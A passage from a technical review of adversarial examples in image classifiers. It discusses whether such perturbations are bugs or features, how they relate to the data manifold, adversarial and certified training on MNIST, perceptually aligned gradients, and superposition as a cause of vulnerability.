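Nakkiran's attack fooled the original network on about 99% of images, so an attacker who looks for errors without shared features can find them easily. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They add that the result supports their explanation of transfer, since the perturbations that carried no features also didn't transfer. The result also weakens Wallace's account, because the labels on these images also match the original network's answers, yet training on them doesn't copy that network.

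In the first row of the table, the new network classified images by their visible content more often than by the perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues report the opposite in their experiments, so the result seems to depend on the attack.

Nakkiran also built a classification problem with no vulnerable direction in the data. The images are nearly all black or nearly all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.9, but after a ResNet-18 had fitted 10,000 such images, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost all test images. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Fitting the wrong labels made the network vulnerable because it forced the output to change sharply over short distances.

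*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports the same effect in a two-class problem built from one MNIST 0 and one MNIST 1, where networks became more vulnerable as they fitted more wrong labels. MNIST has a few digits that people can't read or would label differently, so fitting wrong labels may cause some of its adversarial examples. It can't explain all of them, because softmax regression is vulnerable even though it doesn't fit the training labels closely.

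### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often the perturbations found by ordinary PGD are "bugs" and how often they use features of the data. For every successful attack on a CIFAR-10 network, they gave the original and altered images to four other networks with the same design but different random starts. They counted the perturbation as a bug if the average output of these networks hardly changed, and as using features if the average output changed about as much as it does between real images of the two classes.

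With an L-infinity limit of 3/255, the change was less than a tenth of that difference for 39.6% of the successful attacks. This share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that weak attacks often exploit bugs, while stronger ones mostly use features.

A short step along a shared feature can count as a bug by this measure, because the other networks' boundaries may lie slightly farther in the same direction, as with the L-BFGS perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues scaled up. Scaling up the CIFAR-10 "bugs" in the same way would show whether they are bugs or short steps along shared features.

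*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examined four kinds of training and found that non-robust features taken from ordinary classifiers were largely useless to networks that learned without labels, while robust features remained useful. The paper calls the non-robust features shortcuts. They still predict labels, but they seem less fundamental to the images than the word "feature" suggests.

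### Features that point off the manifold

The experiments above seem to conflict with the view that adversarial examples leave the data manifold, but a direction can be normal to the manifold and still predict the label. Suppose that all 3s lie on a flat sheet at height 0.1 and all 7s on a parallel sheet at height −0.1. The feature

f(x) = height / 0.1

is 1 for every 3 and −1 for every 7, so it is perfectly useful. An attacker who lowers a 3 by 0.15 changes f from 1 to −0.5, so f is not robust to changes of that size. Height is at right angles to both sheets, so the altered 3 is off the manifold, and the perturbation has reversed a real feature of the data.

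A weight on height helps to separate the classes, so training on these data favors it in every network, unlike the normal weights left over from a random start. In this example the feature is off the manifold, whereas Nakkiran describes the gradient as the sum of a feature part on the manifold and a random part off it. Whether a perturbation transfers is therefore evidence about what it contains, but poor evidence about its direction relative to the manifold.

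Adding a faint copy of the average 3 to an image of a 7 makes many classifiers more likely to label it a 3, even though handwritten 7s don't have a faint 3 in the background. Tanay and Griffin found roughly this pattern in perturbations against linear MNIST classifiers.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove something close to this for a network with one hidden layer. Under their assumptions, the trained network has a flat decision boundary, and the perturbation towards label y′ is

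r = ε y′ Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ / ‖Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ‖,

where the xₖ are the training images, the yₖ are their labels (1 or −1) and the λₖ are positive weights. The perturbation is therefore a sum of images from one class minus a sum of images from the other. It contains information about both classes, though a sum of hundreds of digits is not a digit.

The proof assumes that the training images are almost perpendicular to each other, but MNIST digits are not. For 60,000 images of norm 9, the proof requires every inner product between two of them to be smaller than 0.0005. The average pixel value in MNIST is 0.13, so the average inner product is at least 0.13² × 784 = 13. Later theory for wide two-layer networks does not need this assumption.

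### Adversarial training on MNIST

Adversarial training is meant to stop a network from using non-robust features. At every step, an attack alters the training images to raise the loss, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their single-gradient attack and reduced a maxout network's test error on ordinary MNIST digits.

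*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) trained a convolutional network on PGD examples with an L-infinity limit of 0.3. The network classified 98.8% of ordinary test digits correctly. Its accuracy was 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and one random start, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. Later attacks reduced accuracy to about 88%. Unlike most defences from that period, this one has held up under the attack it was designed for.

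Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound, because a better attack may find more errors. A verified figure counts only the digits for which a proof rules out every perturbation within the limit. One method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel with the range of values it could take and computes the resulting range at each layer. For a linear score, the lowest possible value is

w · x + b − ε‖w‖₁.

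In the earlier two-class example with equal weights, this calculation guarantees the label up to ε = 0.018, where the fast gradient sign method reaches the boundary. In a deep network, the ranges are wider than necessary because the calculation ignores that units in a layer depend on the same pixels. Researchers therefore train networks to keep these ranges narrow.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) verified about 92% accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.3 in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) reached about 93.6%, among the highest published figures. So networks now have a higher guaranteed accuracy than Madry and colleagues' network had under the attacks of 2017.

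These figures are weaker evidence about handwriting than they seem, because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and a change of 0.3 can't move either kind past 0.5. Rounding each pixel to black or white therefore removes every permitted change except those to grey pixels, which are mostly at the edges of strokes. Madry and colleagues found that the first layer of their network had learned to apply thresholds like this. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott et al., 2018) reports that the network did little better than simple thresholding and was highly susceptible to attacks that limit the L2 norm or the number of altered pixels. For example, turning three pixels from black to white gets past any threshold and has an L2 norm of only 1.73.

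### Perturbations that look like digits

The loss gradient of an ordinary MNIST network looks like noise. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow the strokes and edges of the image. When they attacked such a network with large perturbations, the altered images began to look like the wrong class. On a digit, this means the perturbation fades some strokes and draws parts of others.

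Ilyas and colleagues explain the change with a model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. In an example with two directions, the class averages are at 1 and −1 in the first, with a standard deviation of 1, and at 0.1 and −0.1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best ordinary classifier weights each direction by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It relies mainly on the second direction because it separates the classes better, although the class averages are much closer together there.

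Their theorem says that adversarial training with an L2 limit has the same effect as replacing each variance v with

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where a stronger attack corresponds to a smaller λ. This greatly increases a very small variance, so the classifier relies less on that direction. The table shows the result for two illustrative values of λ.

| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy | Distance from class average to boundary | Angle between gradient and line joining averages |
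| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1 and 40 | 98.7% | 0.12 | 83° |
| Robust, λ = 10 | 0.84 and 0.85 | 86.4% | 0.77 | 40° |
| Robust, λ = 1 | 0.38 and 0.10 | 84.7% | 0.99 | 8° |

The ordinary classifier's gradient is almost at right angles to the difference between the average images of the two classes. Robust training turns the gradient towards that difference, so the perturbation looks more like a change of class. It also makes the classifier stop using a useful feature, which lowers its accuracy.

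In *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain the same change in terms of the manifold. They prove that a network's gradient lies nearly along the manifold if the network's output is much less sensitive to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. In the earlier linear example, where the tangent weights have norm 1, reducing the norm of the normal weights from 3 to 0.3 raises the tangent share of the gradient's squared length from 10% to 92%, so an attack that follows the new gradient mostly changes the handwriting.

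They found this pattern in networks trained on adversarial examples, smoothed with random noise, or trained with a penalty on the size of the gradient. The networks that were most robust off the manifold, relative to their robustness along it, had gradients most like those of generative models. This agrees with the results of noise training on Squiggles. They also describe a regime of excessive robustness, in which a network becomes insensitive to changes along the manifold too, which worsens both its accuracy and the appearance of its gradients.

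Perturbations against a robust network don't always look like strokes. Schott and colleagues found that the perturbations against Madry and colleagues' network made little sense to people. That network's robustness comes largely from its thresholds, and an attack that gets past them can still exploit directions unrelated to handwriting.

### Changes that alter the digit

A network can also be too insensitive. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for small changes that alter the digit people see but not the network's answer. Their attack finds a similar-looking digit of another class, lines it up with the original and adds the parts that differ, keeping the change within the allowed size.

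People gave the altered digit a new label in about a fifth of cases when the L-infinity limit was 0.3, and in over a third when it was 0.4. When the researchers made the changes by hand, people relabeled 88% of the digits at 0.4. One network they tested had a verified accuracy of 87% at that limit, which means that for 87% of digits it would keep the original label under any change within the limit, even if people no longer saw the original digit.

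If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.4, they can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, leaving the faded stroke only slightly brighter than the new one. At a limit of 0.5, they can turn any digit into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could identify.

This only appears to conflict with the smallest L-infinity gap that Risse and colleagues measured between digits of different classes, which was 0.88. That gap is between digits drawn in full black and white, but people can also read digits drawn in grey, so the gap between real images overstates how large a change is safe.

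The usual perturbation limit of 0.3 is already too large for some digits. If a fifth of digits can change class within it, a network with a verified accuracy of 93.6% must keep the old label on many images that people would relabel. Higher verified accuracy at a fixed limit is therefore not always an improvement. It would be better to set the limit for each image, below the smallest change that alters what people see. For L2 attacks, half the smallest gap between classes, or about 1.5, is a cautious guide.

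The problem affects adversarial training more than the earlier measurements of where adversarial digits lie. PGD against an ordinary network mostly adds speckle, which seldom turns one digit into another. Against a robust network, PGD is more likely to add real strokes, and training with a large perturbation limit then trains the network to ignore them.

### Superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) looks for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores features. A layer with n units has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most images, the network can store more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlapping features interfere little with each other on ordinary images, but an attacker can activate many of them at once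 so that their small effects on a target feature add up.

The toy model compresses 100 features into 20 units and reconstructs them. If the 100 feature directions have length 1 and are spread evenly, the squared overlaps of any one direction with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. Before the network's final nonlinearity, an L2 perturbation can therefore shift the reconstruction of one feature √5 (about 2.24) times as far as it could without overlaps.

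Gorton and Lewis varied how often each feature was present. Rarer features led to more superposition, and models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition in the same models. The one exception to the trend was that vulnerability fell when the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number.

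The experiments on real networks used versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with different levels of robustness. Superposition can't be measured directly in these networks, so sparse autoencoders were trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. They rebuilt the activations of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, while a single gradient step raised it only to 128.

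The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes only from the toy models. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in ResNet-18 to see whether its robustness changed. A robust network's activations may also be easier to reconstruct because it uses fewer features, whether or not those features overlap.

Superposition can't be the only cause of adversarial examples on MNIST. The L-BFGS attack fools softmax regression on every digit, even though the model has no hidden layer in which to store features and its ten templates fit easily into 784 dimensions. Superposition could still make deep networks more vulnerable. The theory doesn't predict how much of a perturbation is normal to the data manifold, so it is compatible with errors on or off the manifold.

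### Transfer near the manifold

If networks agree near the manifold and differ away from it, perturbations that stay near it should transfer better. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) base an attack on this idea in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*. At each step, they apply an operation meant to bring the altered image closer to the manifold, then compute the gradient from the result. The attack starts from a perturbation chosen to work on several slightly different copies of the network.

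They report better transfer for ten existing attacks on 12 other networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. They also measured how far the attack moved an image's representation inside these networks. The shift was larger than with a strong earlier method, by 99.8% in transformers and 32.9% in convolutional networks. These percentages aren't gains in success rate, because a larger shift doesn't always change the label.

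The operation is often just resizing the image or reducing the number of grey levels. Both remove fine detail, but an image can be smooth without being close to real data, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such operations only approximate a projection. The better transfer could come from removing fine detail that only one network responds to, or from using several copies of the network. Separating these explanations would require a control that removes an equally large part of the perturbation without bringing the image closer to the manifold.

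Nakkiran did the reverse of this experiment. He removed what networks share, and transfer almost disappeared. Both results show that transferable perturbations use patterns that many networks respond to. Neither experiment measured the distance to a known manifold, and the example of the two parallel sheets shows that a shared pattern can point straight off the manifold. The synthetic letters of Stutz and colleagues would allow a direct test, because the program that draws them gives the exact distance to the manifold. Researchers could make perturbations of equal length along the manifold and off it, then count how many of each kind fool a second network.
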